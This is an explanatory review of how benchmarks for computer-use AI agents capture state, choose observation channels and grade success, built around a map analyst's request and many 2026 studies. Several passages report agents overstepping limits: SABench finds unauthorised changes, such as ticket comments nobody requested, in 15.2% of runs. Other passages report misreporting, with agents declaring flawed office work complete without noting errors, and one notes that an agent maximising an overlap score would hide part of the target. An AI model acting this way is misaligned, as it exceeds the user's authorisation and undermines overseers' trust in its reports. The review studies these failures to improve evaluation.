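Replacing a live website with a copy stops it from changing, but each way of making the copy has a drawback. Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026) explain in *WebAnything* that copies built with human help need separate work for every site, generated sites can differ from the originals, and recordings respond only to actions that someone has captured. Their system automatically rebuilt 244 sites from real web addresses. *MAS-Bench* (2025) restores the phone from a snapshot but still uses live apps such as Amazon and YouTube. Its dedicated test accounts keep the recommendations fairly stable.

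Even a perfect copy of the software would leave out the user. On a prepared machine, the agent has the mouse and keyboard to itself. *OpenGCUA* points out that on someone's own computer, the owner may keep working, change the request halfway through or be the only person who can renew an expired login. Windows open and move while the model is reasoning, so a button may have moved by the time the agent clicks.

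Shared control also complicates the analyst's request. If the analyst asks for the objects "here" while viewing the harbour, then pans to the airfield while the agent is working, "here" presumably still means the harbour. An agent that reads the map view after the pan will search the wrong place, unless the harness recorded the view when the request arrived.

Benchmark writers can reproduce some of this without giving up control. The saved state can include clutter, such as the distracting files *OS-Omni* adds to its starting states. A script can also deliver interruptions at set points, much as OSWorld 2.0 sends messages in the middle of a task. A person sharing the computer is harder to reproduce, because their actions depend partly on the agent's.

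OpenGCUA has started testing agents on real Macs with four tasks, including filling in a PDF form and comparing hotels. GPT-6 Astra completed all four and Claude Opus 5 completed three. With one selected run per task, that difference could easily be due to chance.

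## How does the agent find out what the state is?

An agent's observation channel is the route by which it gets information about the state. Two agents can start from identical copies of the map software and still know very different things about it, for example if one gets a screenshot and the other gets the coordinates of the map's corners as numbers.

*HealthAdminBench* (2026), a benchmark of administrative work in healthcare, uses O(s) for what the agent observes when the software is in state s. Suppose the analyst's request has different correct results in states s and s′, but O(s) = O(s′). The agent can't tell from this observation which state the software is in, so any single answer is wrong in at least one of them. To find out, it has to take an action that produces a new observation, such as opening a panel.

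Different system states often look alike on screen. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (Pillai, Nayak and Chen, 2026) divides the state of a desktop into what is visible, hidden application state such as the selection and clipboard, saved files, running processes, and the context of the task. A screenshot is only a rendering of this state. For example, a saved and an unsaved document may differ on screen by one character in the title bar. The paper also lists failure to recover hidden state among the known failures in OSWorld 2.0.

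### Four channels on one map

If the request is "Count the vessels here and export them", with the harbour in view and the imagery from 3 May loaded, the agent needs to know the area and the date.

| Channel | What the agent can learn | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | The visible harbour, place labels, open panels | Exact coordinates, and the date if no open panel shows it |
| Accessibility tree or page source | Names of buttons and layers, text in fields | The map itself, if the software draws it as a picture |
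| Tool that returns state | The map's bounding box, as four exact numbers | Anything the tool's developer left out, and any change since the call |
| State written into the prompt | Whatever the harness includes, before the agent does anything | Whatever the harness leaves out |

Screenshots work with nearly any software that has a screen. *OS-Omni* uses only screenshots for its main results because they don't depend on every application exposing clean structured data. But the agent has to extract the information it needs from the pixels. If the detector requires coordinates, for example, the agent might read a place label on the map and look it up, or estimate the coordinates.

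The agent also has to track changes across several screenshots without seeing the events between them. Pillai and colleagues gave eight models three shuffled screenshots from one recording. The best model ordered them correctly 65.1% of the time.

The accessibility tree gives the agent text instead of pixels. In *A11y-Compressor* (2026), agents that read a text version of the tree completed substantially more tasks than agents that used screenshots. The screenshot agents often clicked slightly off target. However, the text didn't distinguish an open dialogue box from the window behind it, so an agent could try to press buttons that the dialogue was blocking.

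Trees can also be too long to give the agent in full. *MCP-Driven Accessibility Tree Standardization for AI-Powered Screen Reader Agents* (2026) describes an agent whose harness cuts the tree off at a fixed length, so the agent may not receive the entry for the layer it needs. Some benchmarks also provide tidier trees than real software does. For example, HealthAdminBench gives each button and field a stable identifier, which real medical-record systems typically don't expose.

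Maps are a hard case for this channel, because a program that draws its map as a single image may list it as one element with nothing inside. Other programs put each marker in the page. The natural-history map in *Conversational AI-Enhanced Exploration System to Query Large-Scale Digitised Collections* (2026) fetches specimen records only for the area in view, and again when the user pans or zooms. If an agent counted the loaded records to find the size of the collection, it would get only the number of specimens in that area.

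*Tactile* (2026) reads accessibility data where there is any, then tries text recognition, and uses the screen image for regions that neither describes.

A tool that returns the bounding box gives the agent the exact area, but someone has to build it first. *CUA-Universe* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) made 16 desktop programs, including the map program QGIS, usable both by screen and by command. The 38 commands for QGIS can list the layers in a project, describe or filter a layer, change the coordinate system, and add a map to a print layout. One command, "layout_sync_extent", seems from its name to match the area shown in a layout to some other extent.

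No command is listed specifically for returning the map area on the analyst's screen, though a general one such as "project_info" might include it. But the commands work on the project file, and a user can pan the map without saving, so the file may hold an older view. Even with 38 commands, an agent would probably need a screenshot to be sure what "here" means.

Finally, the harness can add a description of the state to the prompt, such as "Map view: 37.93 to 37.95 north, 23.60 to 23.65 east. Loaded imagery: 3 May." The agent then receives q + d(s), where q is the original prompt and d(s) is the description. If d(s) contains everything relevant, the task is no longer state-dependent, because the words alone determine the correct result, just as they would if the request named Piraeus and the date.

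Giving the agent a description of the state is good design for a product, since the software already has the coordinates. In a benchmark, it removes the test of whether the agent can find the state. Some difficulty can remain. For example, if the description includes both the visible area and a drawn region, the agent still has to decide which of them "here" refers to.

### Turning the screen into text

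*ReALM* (Moniz, Krishnan and colleagues, 2024) is an Apple project on phone requests such as "Call the bottom one". Its model reads only text, so the description of the screen has to show where things are.

1. Detectors find items that the user might mean, such as phone numbers and addresses, and the text around them. Each item has a box that marks its position.
2. A program takes the centre of every box and sorts the centres from top to bottom, then from left to right.
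3. Items at nearly the same height go on one line, separated by tabs. Lower items go on the next line.
4. The program numbers the items the user might mean. The model replies with the number of the right one, or several numbers, or 0 if none fits.

One example is an estate agent's page with two phone numbers side by side. The text version has both numbers on its last line, so a request for the number "at the bottom-right" refers to the second.

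The largest version of Moniz and colleagues' model chose exactly the right items for 93.0% of about 1,900 on-screen requests, and even the smallest, with 80 million parameters, got 88.9%. GPT-4, which also received a screenshot, got 90.1%. A few lines of text can therefore preserve enough of a page's layout for most requests like these. The comparison with GPT-4 doesn't show that text is a better channel than pictures, because their model had been trained on about 10,000 requests of the same kind and GPT-4 had not.

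The model's job was also narrower than the analyst's, because other software had already found the candidates and the model only had to choose among them. Moniz and colleagues say the method may fail on requests that depend on finer positions, and that it doesn't cover images and graphics. On the analyst's map, the method would keep the port's label but lose the ships. They suggest dividing the screen into a grid as a next step.

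### Looking up what lies in view

*IMAIA* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a grid in Maps Plus, the part of the system that handles questions about maps, such as "What is the lake at the top right part of the map?"

1. It determines where the map is centred and how far the user has zoomed in.
2. It divides the view into square tiles, each with a code that fixes its position on Earth, and the model GPT-4o marks the tiles that contain roads, parks or water.
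3. GPT-4o works out which part of the view the question is about, and the system asks a map database, Azure Maps, what is there.
4. It adds the names it finds to the question and passes everything back to GPT-4o, which answers.

The centre and zoom are enough to recover the visible area if the system also knows the size of the window. On a standard web map, a window w pixels wide at zoom level z covers

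degrees of longitude = 360 × w / (256 × 2ᶻ)

A window of 1,024 pixels at zoom level 14 therefore covers about 0.088 degrees, which is nearly 8 kilometres at Piraeus.

Deng and colleagues tested the system on 4,300 questions that GPT-4o had written about places in and around ten American cities. They gave the same model increasing amounts of help.

| What GPT-4o received with the question | Correct |
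|---|---|
| A picture of the map | 39.30% |
| The picture and its coordinates | 41.46% |
| The picture and a description of the location, such as the city and landmarks | 42.74% |
| The picture and the results of the Maps Plus lookup | 89.83% |

The coordinates specify exactly where "here" is, but they added only about two points. GPT-4o presumably can't identify what stands at a given latitude and longitude, so the coordinates were of little use until something looked them up. The analyst's agent has less of this problem because it can pass the coordinates straight to the detector.

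The last row may overstate the system's performance. Deng and colleagues don't say where their list of places came from. If it came from Azure Maps, the lookup searched a database that was certain to contain every answer.

### The same model through different channels

Three studies from 2026 ran the same models on the same tasks through more than one channel. *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues) compared agents that see and click the screen with agents that type commands. *ASIL* (Xie and Chen) compared screenshots with a structured text description of the software's state. Shi and colleagues gave agents the screen alone, and then the screen and commands together.

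| Tasks | Model | Screen only | Other channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 440 tasks in 18 programs | GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% with commands |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% with commands |
| 380 tasks in 15 programs | GPT-5.4 | 6.6% | 81.6% with structured state |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.6% | 81.2% with structured state |
| 244 tasks from OSWorld | GPT-5.5 | 66.8% | 68.0% with screen and commands |
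| | Kimi K2.5 | 53.7% | 54.5% with screen and commands |

GPT-5.4 did much better with the screen in one study and much worse with it in another. Each of these percentages measures a model together with its channel, so quoting one as a measure of the model alone would be a mistake. Each channel also has its own set of actions in all three studies, so the differences aren't purely due to what the agent could observe.

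Zhou and colleagues have the most careful design. They gave both kinds of agent the same starting states and the same checks on the final state. They wrote instructions that described only the outcome, and removed tasks that made sense in just one interface. The agents with commands could inspect files but had to make all changes through a ready-made set of commands for each program.

The best of these agents, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex, completed 48.2% of the tasks. The commands were the main obstacle, since they could reliably produce only 37.6% of the results the grader checked for. The researchers then had GPT-5.5 repair the commands, using the grader's code as a guide, and its completion rate rose to 69.3%. They treat that figure as an upper bound, since a developer wouldn't normally know what a grader will look for.

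Some failures happened because the commands didn't expose the relevant state. One task was to change the default sample format in the audio editor Audacity to 32-bit float. The commands gave no access to the program's general preferences, so the agent guessed from the settings it could see and changed one with a similar name, leaving the default sample format as it was. This is similar to counting vessels in the wrong imagery, because nothing in the agent's view showed that it had the wrong object.

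In another case, the agent had to add a sphere labelled "Planet" to a drawing in FreeCAD, a design program. When someone adds a sphere through the graphical interface, FreeCAD internally names it "Sphere", and the grader looked for that name. The agent failed because it had used "Planet" as the internal name too. That seems harsh, as the request never mentioned an internal name. A check based on the interface's defaults can also favour agents that use the interface.

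Agents using the screen missed other things. One made three correct labels in Audacity, went through the export dialogue and declared the task done, but the exported file didn't exist. The agent could have discovered this by checking the folder. Not knowing the procedure seems to have been a smaller problem. With step-by-step directions added to 176 tasks, GPT-5.4's success rate rose only from 59.7% to 60.2%, although it worked about a fifth faster.

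The gap in Xie and Chen's study is very large, but the comparison is less even. Their structured description lists things a screenshot may leave out, such as which document is active and what the agent can edit. The agent that reads this description sets values directly, so one action can replace many clicks. Its prompts also included hints about what counted as success, which the screen agents didn't get. GPT-5.4 completed 29 of 30 tasks with the hints and 26 without them, so the hints explain only a small part of the gap.

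The very low scores with screenshots are harder to explain. GPT-5.4 scored 6.6% here but 59.1% in Zhou and colleagues' study. The tasks differ, and many of Xie and Chen's require building a complete workflow from scratch. On 60 easier tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 53.3%, in line with its score in the other study, but GPT-5.4 reached only 15.0%. The harness may have suited GPT-5.4 badly. GPT-5.4's 75-point gap shouldn't be read as the general advantage of structured state.

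Xie and Chen also ran two comparisons that come closer to isolating the effect of what the agent observes. In one, on 44 tasks in the image editor GIMP, they added screenshots to the structured description and kept the same actions. The average score went from 44.1 to 43.7. Screenshots may be useless to an agent that has no way to act on what it sees in them, which is roughly the explanation Xie and Chen give. The result therefore isn't evidence that an agent can do without looking at a map.

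They also compared their layer with the interfaces that two programs already provide for other software. On 60 LibreOffice tasks, their layer scored 28 to 38 points higher than LibreOffice's own interface, which gives full access to the program's automation features. On 20 tasks in the diagram editor draw.io, it tied with the existing tools for one model and trailed them for the other. The way a developer organises structured state can therefore matter about as much as whether the developer provides it.

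Shi and colleagues found that giving models commands as well as the screen barely helped those that hadn't trained with commands. Five such models gained about one to three points, and some of that may have come from an extra sentence in the prompt that gave the location of the task's file. The choice of tasks may also have limited the gain, because they left out OSWorld's operating-system tasks. Epoch AI counts about 15% of OSWorld tasks as needing only a terminal, and presumably many of those are operating-system tasks. A small model that they had trained on both channels improved from 23.4% to 40.2% when it got the commands, so an agent may have to learn to use a channel before it helps much.

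An agent can also observe the state through one interface and act through another. Shi and colleagues designed 160 further tasks to need both the screen and commands. GPT-5.5 got the best score on these tasks while acting only through commands, but it received screenshots throughout, so it may have been checking the screen without clicking on it.

### Office work from screenshots alone

Newer models have largely closed the gap for ordinary office work. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (December 2026) describes 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The agents got screenshots and could click, type and scroll. They had no accessibility tree, extracted document text or direct access to the files. The page source wouldn't have helped much, because these programs draw much of their interface, including the spreadsheet grid, as a picture.

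A program checked the saved files item by item and gave partial credit. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 all scored 98%. Five models, including Terra and Opus, lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving, which had been a major weakness of screenshot agents.

Most of the remaining errors were in reading. Artificial Analysis examined where seven models lost points and found that misread values accounted for between 48% and 100% of each model's lost points. Opus lost all of its points, and Astra over 90% of its, on two tasks that involve following a drawn line. This weakness is worrying for the analyst's request, where the agent may have to see which ships are inside a drawn region.

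The agents seldom noticed their mistakes. Of 400 finished attempts that lost points, in 349 the agent reported the work as done and mentioned no limitation. Trying again often didn't help. For four of the models, 29% to 54% of the losses were on items the model got wrong on every attempt.

The top models scored two to three points higher on the same tasks when they had tools for running code instead of a browser. An attempt by Terra cost about 9 cents with code and 17 cents with the browser, and one by Opus cost 94 cents and $2.90. So for these models and documents, screenshots work nearly as well as direct access to the file but cost two to three times as much.

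The 98% may not carry over to the analyst's map. Artificial Analysis's sample brief specifies that the June total goes in cell C5, so the agent doesn't have to work out which cell the user means. And an agent that misreads the edge of a drawn region may well misread it the same way on a second look. With a tool that returns the region's corners, it could find the edge in one call. Anyone who publishes a score for "Detect all objects here" should say whether the agent had that tool.

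## How is success decided, and how often is the verdict wrong?

To decide whether an agent has completed a request like the analyst's, benchmarks that run real software tend to use a final-state check rather than rely on the agent's own report. After the run, a program inspects the software and compares its state with what the task requires. For OSWorld, Xie and colleagues wrote a checking script for every task, drawing on 134 checking functions.

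Such a check is usually a list of conditions, and the run passes only if all of them hold:

pass = c₁(s_T) × c₂(s_T) × … × cₘ(s_T)

Here s_T is the state at the end of the run, and each c is 1 if its condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. For the harbour task, the conditions might be that the map shows a detection for every ship in the drawn region and that no detections lie outside that region.

A final-state check suits tasks that an agent can complete in many ways. For example, an agent can filter images by place, date and sensor in six equally good orders. A grader that compared the agent's calls with one reference sequence would reject five of them. GeoLLM-QA's correctness ratio has a related fault, since it penalises harmless extra calls. A final-state check accepts all six orders, and it also accepts the result if the agent sets the filters by clicking through the menus.

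The task writer still has to choose what to compare. Two correct runs rarely leave the machine in exactly the same state, because timestamps and lists of recent files will differ, so a checker that required the whole state to match would fail nearly every run. But any selection of conditions can be too strict or too lax. Epoch AI found an OSWorld task whose checker is too strict. The user asks for rental cars available "from the 10th to the 11th of next month", and the checker also requires the pickup and return times to be noon, which the user never mentioned.

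### When is a map view right?

Map views show how much the verdict depends on the comparison method. For example, if the target is a square of sea 10 km on each side, the grader might score the agent's final view by intersection over union, which is the area shared by the view and the target divided by the total area they cover.

| Final view | Intersection over union | Share of the target in view |
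|---|---|---|
| Exactly the target | 1 | 100% |
| Same size, shifted 1 km east | 90 / 110 = 0.82 | 90% |
| Same centre, twice as wide and high | 100 / 400 = 0.25 | 100% |

The shifted view, which cuts off a strip that may contain ships, gets a good score, while the large view, which shows the analyst the whole target, gets a terrible one. Zooming out one level on a standard web map doubles the width and height of the area shown, so one extra click lowers a perfect score to 0.25.

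Screens make this worse because they aren't square. In a window with the usual 16:9 proportions, the tightest view that shows the whole target is 10 km high and 17.8 km wide, and it scores only 0.56. A closer view, 7.5 km high and 13.3 km wide, cuts off a quarter of the target but scores 0.60, so an agent that tried to maximise this score would hide part of the harbour from the analyst.

A view can leave out part of the target or include too much else, and the right comparison depends on which error matters to the user.

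**Equality** makes sense when the user wants a specific stored value. If the analyst says "Go back to the view I saved this morning", the software has stored the exact centre and zoom, and any difference beyond rounding is an error. Equality also makes sense for things the agent should leave alone. "Count the vessels here" is not a request to move the map, so a strict grader could require the final view to equal the starting one, while a more relaxed grader would ignore the view.

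**Overlap** suits tasks where missing area and extra area both cause errors. For example, if the agent has to draw a region around the harbour and run a detector inside it, the detector will miss ships if the region is too small and include ships from outside the harbour if it is too large. The writer can work out the threshold from the error the user would tolerate. If the target is a square of side a, shifting the region by d gives an overlap of (a − d)/(a + d), and enlarging it k times in each direction gives 1/k². A threshold of 0.8 therefore allows a shift of about 1.1 km for the 10 km square, or a region about 12% too wide and high. Comparing the detections themselves is better where possible, because a narrow strip of quayside can hold more ships than several square kilometres of open water.

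**Containment** fits requests such as "Show me the harbour", where the analyst needs to see all of the harbour and doesn't much mind seeing some of the town. The grader also needs an upper limit on the size of the view, or a map of the whole world would pass. Epoch AI found that an OSWorld task lacks such a limit. The user has a spreadsheet zoomed to 260% and asks the agent to "zoom out a little bit". The checker tests only whether the zoom level has gone down, so an agent that zooms out to an unreadable 10% passes.

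### "Five airplanes" and "5 planes"

In some tasks, the agent must answer in words instead of changing the software. If the reference answer is "five airplanes" and the agent replies "5 planes", a grader that requires identical text marks a correct answer wrong. Counting shared words is even less reliable. It scores the wrong answer "four airplanes" higher than "5 planes", because only the wrong answer shares a word with the reference.

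Many benchmarks instead check whether the reply contains a required piece of text. If that text is "5 planes", the check accepts "There are 5 planes" but also "There are 15 planes". It also accepts a reply that lists every possible answer. *Surfer 2* (2025), a report on a computer-operating agent, counts 176 WebArena tasks that use this kind of matching and 45 that require an exact match, and describes false passes among the 176.

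The usual remedy is to convert the reply into data before comparing it. If the grader turns both "five" and "5" into the number 5, and treats "planes" and "airplanes" as the same class, these differences in wording don't affect the verdict. *TimeWarp* uses separate comparisons for text, numbers and lists, and its verdicts agreed with those of a language-model judge 99.87% of the time. This suggests that formatting rarely causes errors, but both graders could still be using the same wrong reference answer.

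The grader can often avoid the problem by checking the detections on the analyst's map instead of the agent's description of them. If the analyst asked a question, the grader still needs to check the reply, because the map can show five correct markers while the agent tells the analyst there are six.

### Changes nobody asked for

A list of conditions covers only what its author thought to include. If the agent detects every ship but also deletes last week's annotations, the two harbour conditions above still hold, so the run passes.

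*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures how often something like this happens. Its benchmark, SABench, has 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task has a starting state, a goal, and a list of the changes the user has authorised. After a run, a program takes every successful change the agent made, replays the changes on a copy of the starting state to see whether they meet the goal, and then computes

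unauthorised changes = changes made − changes authorised

The list of authorised changes also covers a little bookkeeping, such as marking an email as read after answering it.

In one task, the user asks the agent to respond to a client's complaint about a software timeout. The complaint is in the inbox, and the ticket system has an open ticket about the same problem. The user has authorised a reply to the client, but four of the 11 models also added a comment to the ticket. A check that tests only whether the agent achieved the goal passes all four.

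Agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that met the goal. The second figure overstates how often a check of the goal alone would wrongly pass a run, because 45 of the tasks have no goal conditions and every run of them meets the goal automatically. The requests in these tasks are ambiguous, such as an instruction to forward "Alice's Q3 Plan email" when Alice has sent two with that subject, and the agent should ask which one is meant. When these tasks are excluded, 4.1% of the runs that met the goal included an unauthorised change, and a grader that checked only the goal would wrongly pass them.

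The models also differed much less in how often they met the goal than in how often they made unauthorised changes. GPT-5.4 met the goal in 88.1% of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 87.6%, but GPT-5.4 made unauthorised changes in 7.5% of runs and DeepSeek in 23.9%. The starting state also seems to affect the rate of unauthorised changes, which was 9.4% when the item in question stood alone and 21 to 22% when it belonged to a series or thread or had related records in another program. All 11 models are older than the strongest current ones, whose rates may differ.

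People don't always agree about what counts as unauthorised, and some users would welcome the extra comment on the ticket. Three outside annotators judged 106 possible changes without seeing the program's verdicts. They reached no clear majority on 28, and agreed with the program on 72 of the remaining 78. Counting only changes that outsiders can see, such as an email to a client, lowers the overall rate from 15.2% to 7.6%.

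A final-state check can catch many such changes if it compares the whole end state with the starting state and allows only the differences on a list. For the harbour task, the list would include a new layer of detections but not the loss of an old layer. SABench also counts changes that the agent later reverses, which a comparison of the two states would miss. Missing them matters little when the agent deletes and restores a map layer, but more when it cancels a meeting and reinstates it after everyone has received the cancellation.

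### One success or twenty

A correct end state may also be partly luck. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of getting the harbour right each time, and the analyst makes the same request on eight mornings. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all eight succeed is 0.8⁸, or about 0.17.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tests how often agents can repeat a success. Its benchmark, Thinkingbox-Bench, has 507 tasks from shops, hotels, car insurance and internal company support. In a typical task, a customer wants a refund for part of an order, and the agent has to find the order, check the refund policy and change only the right record. Checks on the final records reject wrong, missing and extra changes. Every model attempted every task 20 times, each time from a fresh copy of the same starting state.

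| Model | Average success per attempt | Tasks passed on all 20 attempts | Average success on the other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 47.53% | 36% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 17.60% | 48% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 10.93% | 46% |

The last column follows from the other two. Opus 5 leads Kimi-K3 by only nine points on an average attempt but has nearly three times as many tasks that it always passes. Qwen3.8-27B passed 89.35% of the tasks at least once, so a developer who reported the best of 20 attempts could make it look excellent.

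The results also show that the 0.8⁸ calculation is only an illustration, because it assumes that attempts are independent. If every attempt by Opus 5 had an independent 66.5% chance of success, it would pass all 20 attempts on about 0.03% of the tasks instead of 47.53%. Agents succeed reliably on some tasks and often fail on others, so failures cluster by task. An analyst who repeats one request every morning may therefore find the agent very dependable or nearly useless, and can't tell which to expect from the average.

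Some of the variation probably comes from the simulated user, whose replies to the agent's questions can differ between attempts.

### Where did the run go wrong?

An agent that fails early in a task and an agent that does everything except save the file both fail the final-state check. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to tell such runs apart by breaking 305 computer tasks into 2,814 subgoals, about nine per task, which the agent has to complete in order. People then labelled each step of sample runs, noting which subgoal the step was for, whether that subgoal was possible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. The work took over 5,000 hours and produced 67,264 labels.

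For the main results on OSWorld-Pro, a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judges the steps. Claude Opus 5 completed every feasible subgoal in 75.7% of the tasks, compared with a score of 83.4% on OSWorld. The two benchmarks have different tasks, so the gap doesn't mean that closer inspection found false passes on OSWorld. OSWorld-Pro tasks involve 3.45 programs on average, against 1.34 in OSWorld, and some run on unusual versions of Linux.

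The subgoals are more informative than the headline score. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all of them in 74.8% of the tasks, about the same as Opus 5, but it completed 93.1% of the subgoals overall, compared with 85.6% for Opus 5. If tasks have similar numbers of subgoals, Opus 5 left more than half of the work undone in the tasks it failed, while GPT-5.6 Sol left only about a quarter, so a user would have less to finish by hand when GPT-5.6 Sol failed.

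Wang and colleagues can also see which actions cause trouble. Only 39.0% of Minimax M3's clicks towards feasible subgoals made any progress, compared with 89.0% of Opus 5's. Minimax M3 sometimes missed the button that closes a window. In one run that met all its subgoals, Opus 5 still spent 59 consecutive steps on irrelevant actions.

The judge agreed with the human labels on whether the agent had completed a subgoal in 94.1% of cases, close to the 95.6% for a second person. But each task has nine subgoals, so if errors were independent, a 5.9% error rate would put at least one wrong verdict in over 40% of tasks. Errors probably cluster, which would lower that figure, and not every error changes whether the whole task passes. Still, the seven best models all scored between 70.8% and 77.7%, so their order could easily be due to judging errors.

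Other researchers look for invalid steps. Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prefix Executability*, counted how many runs contained only tool calls that the software could carry out. One agent using GPT-5.4 and a plan written in advance succeeded on 94% of 200 tasks, but only 47% of its runs were free of invalid calls. Whether that is a fault depends on the task. A failed payment call may be alarming, but a failed call can also be an easy way for the agent to learn that the connection is off. ToolSandbox's milestones and OSWorld 2.0's checkpoints grade stages of a run instead. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DynSTEER*, also favour this approach because they consider whole-run verdicts too coarse and step-by-step scores too noisy.

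### An audit of 150 failures

All these methods assume that the grader's verdicts are right. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) checked this for 150 published runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures, and found that 23 of the verdicts (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 cases the agent had completed the task but the grader rejected the result. In the other seven the task was broken, so no agent could have passed.

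The audit worked as follows:

1. The researchers sampled failed runs from each benchmark, spreading them across agents or types of program. Each run came with the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots.
2. Two language models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, separately labelled every run as a real failure, a wrong rejection, a broken task or unclear. They also gave a reason for each real failure.
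3. Two groups of people separately labelled 104 of the runs without seeing the models' answers. These were the 74 on which the models disagreed about the verdict or the reason, plus 30 on which they agreed.
4. For those 104 runs, agreement between the human groups settled the label, and a majority vote settled the rest. For the other 46, the researchers used the label that both models had given.

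| Benchmark | Failures audited | Correct work rejected | Broken task | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop programs) | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena (copied websites) | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena (websites with visual tasks) | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena (ServiceNow's business software) | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| AssistantBench (questions about the live web) | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
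| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% |

The types of error correspond to how the benchmarks grade. WebArena compares text, and its checker once failed an agent that had correctly listed the five posts recommending a single book. OSWorld's checkers missed valid alternative solutions. AssistantBench depends on live websites, and one agent looking for a restaurant met a search-engine error and then a CAPTCHA. An OSWorld task about the battery percentage was impossible because the simulated machine had no battery. WorkArena checks specific fields in a database. The auditors found no wrong verdicts in its 24 runs, but that is too few to rule them out.

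The overall figure is also uncertain. With 150 runs, its 95% confidence interval is 10.4% to 22.0%, and the results for single benchmarks are much less precise. The labels also involve judgement. On the 104 runs that everyone reviewed, the share of verdicts judged wrong ranged from 7.7% by Claude to 20.2% by one of the human groups. That set includes every case on which the models disagreed, so it overstates how much reviewers would disagree on ordinary runs.

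When the researchers removed the screenshots, GPT-5.5 found 8 wrongly rejected runs instead of 14, and Claude found 6 instead of 10. If a research group publishes only its agent's text and actions, readers can't spot many of the grader's mistakes.

Most of the failures, 122 in all, were genuine. In 36 of these, the agent kept repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page showed "No Results". Only nine genuine failures came from choosing the wrong button or coordinates.

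### What the audit implies for a score

In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.5 on all 165 tasks of a smaller version of WebArena. They tested limits of 15 and 25 steps, each with and without written advice on procedure. People then reviewed every run that the checker had marked as failed.

| Setting | Tasks passed, according to the checker | Tasks passed after human review | Share of failures overturned |
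|---|---|---|---|
| 15 steps | 49 | 58 | 7.8% |
| 15 steps, with advice | 49 | 61 | 10.3% |
| 25 steps | 43 | 57 | 11.5% |
| 25 steps, with advice | 51 | 63 | 10.5% |

The review raised the success rate by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points. The share of failures it overturned is close to the 10.7% that Dong and colleagues found across their five benchmarks. It is about half the share they found on WebArena, where their estimate is based on five cases.

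Grading errors did not lower every score equally, and this changed a comparison. By the checker's count, the agent without advice completed six fewer tasks when allowed 25 steps instead of 15, but after the review the difference was one task. One likely reason, given by Gan and colleagues, is that agents sometimes reached a valid result and then ended with an action or answer the checker couldn't accept. A developer who relied on the checker's scores alone might conclude that extra steps do harm.

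Wrong rejections make up a growing share of failures as agents improve. Suppose the checkers for 5% of a benchmark's tasks reject every correct solution. Those tasks account for a tenth of an agent's failures when it scores 50%, and half when it scores 90%.

Neither audit justifies adding the points lost to wrongly failed runs back to published scores, because both teams reviewed only failures and don't know how many passes were undeserved. If checkers wrongly pass as many runs as they wrongly fail, the overall score could be about right even though many individual verdicts are wrong. Dong and colleagues acknowledge this and leave an audit of passes for later work. An undeserved pass is the more dangerous error for the analyst, since the agent may have counted the ships in the wrong harbour and happened to get the right number.

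### What does a pass on OSWorld measure?

Epoch AI's review of OSWorld examined the tasks, not the agents' runs. One reviewer classified every task, a second reviewed a random sample, and the published percentages reflect how often the two agreed. The reviewers concluded that about 10% of the tasks have serious errors, a rate they consider normal for an AI benchmark.

Some checks are too strict, like the car-rental one, and others are too lax, like the zoom one. The reviewers also found a task whose reference answer is 24.93, but they calculated 25.27. In another, the user complains that Chrome always opens an unwanted website and asks "What should I do?" The check requires the agent to change the settings, although an agent that took the question literally would just give advice. A third task mentions an "IMDB Top 30 list", but the reviewers couldn't find a list that clearly fits the description.

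If each of those errors made a task impossible to pass, no agent could score above about 90%. Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% in August 2026, so most of its failures could in principle come from faulty tasks. But some of the errors produce passes, and the maintainers may have repaired others since the review.

The reviewers also asked how much of the benchmark involves operating a graphical interface. About 15% of the tasks need only a terminal, and in a further 30% an agent can replace much of the clicking with commands and short Python programs. One such task is to fill the blank cells in part of a spreadsheet with the value from the cell above. A person would do this in the spreadsheet program, but an agent can edit the file with a few lines of code, and the final-state check accepts either method.

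That is a problem for anyone who treats an OSWorld score as a measure of skill with a mouse, but much less of one for testing whether an agent can find its context. The spreadsheet task doesn't name the file, so even an agent that works entirely in code first has to find out which spreadsheet the user has open.

Ambiguous wording also affects the scores. One instruction asks the agent to align "the first textbox" on three slides, which could mean moving the box or the text inside it. On two of the slides, several boxes form a group, so it isn't obvious what counts as the first. The two reviewers disagreed about whether the task was fair. People completed about 72% of the original OSWorld tasks, and the reviewers infer from this that ambiguity spoils at most 28% of them.

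### Repairing the benchmarks

OSWorld-Verified, the corrected edition of July 2025, fixed more than 300 problems, including ambiguous instructions and unreliable checks. XLANG also moved the tests to cloud machines, which cut a full run from over ten hours to minutes. It began running submitted agents itself so that their results are comparable.

The corrections changed most of the instructions and checking functions, so scores from before and after the update measure different things. Xie and colleagues ask researchers to compare new results only with other new ones. According to Epoch AI, the maintainers then changed about another 10% of the instructions without renaming the benchmark. An agent's score can therefore rise because someone repaired a task it used to fail. Some faults also remained after the update, since the OSWorld runs that Dong and colleagues audited came from the corrected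 edition.

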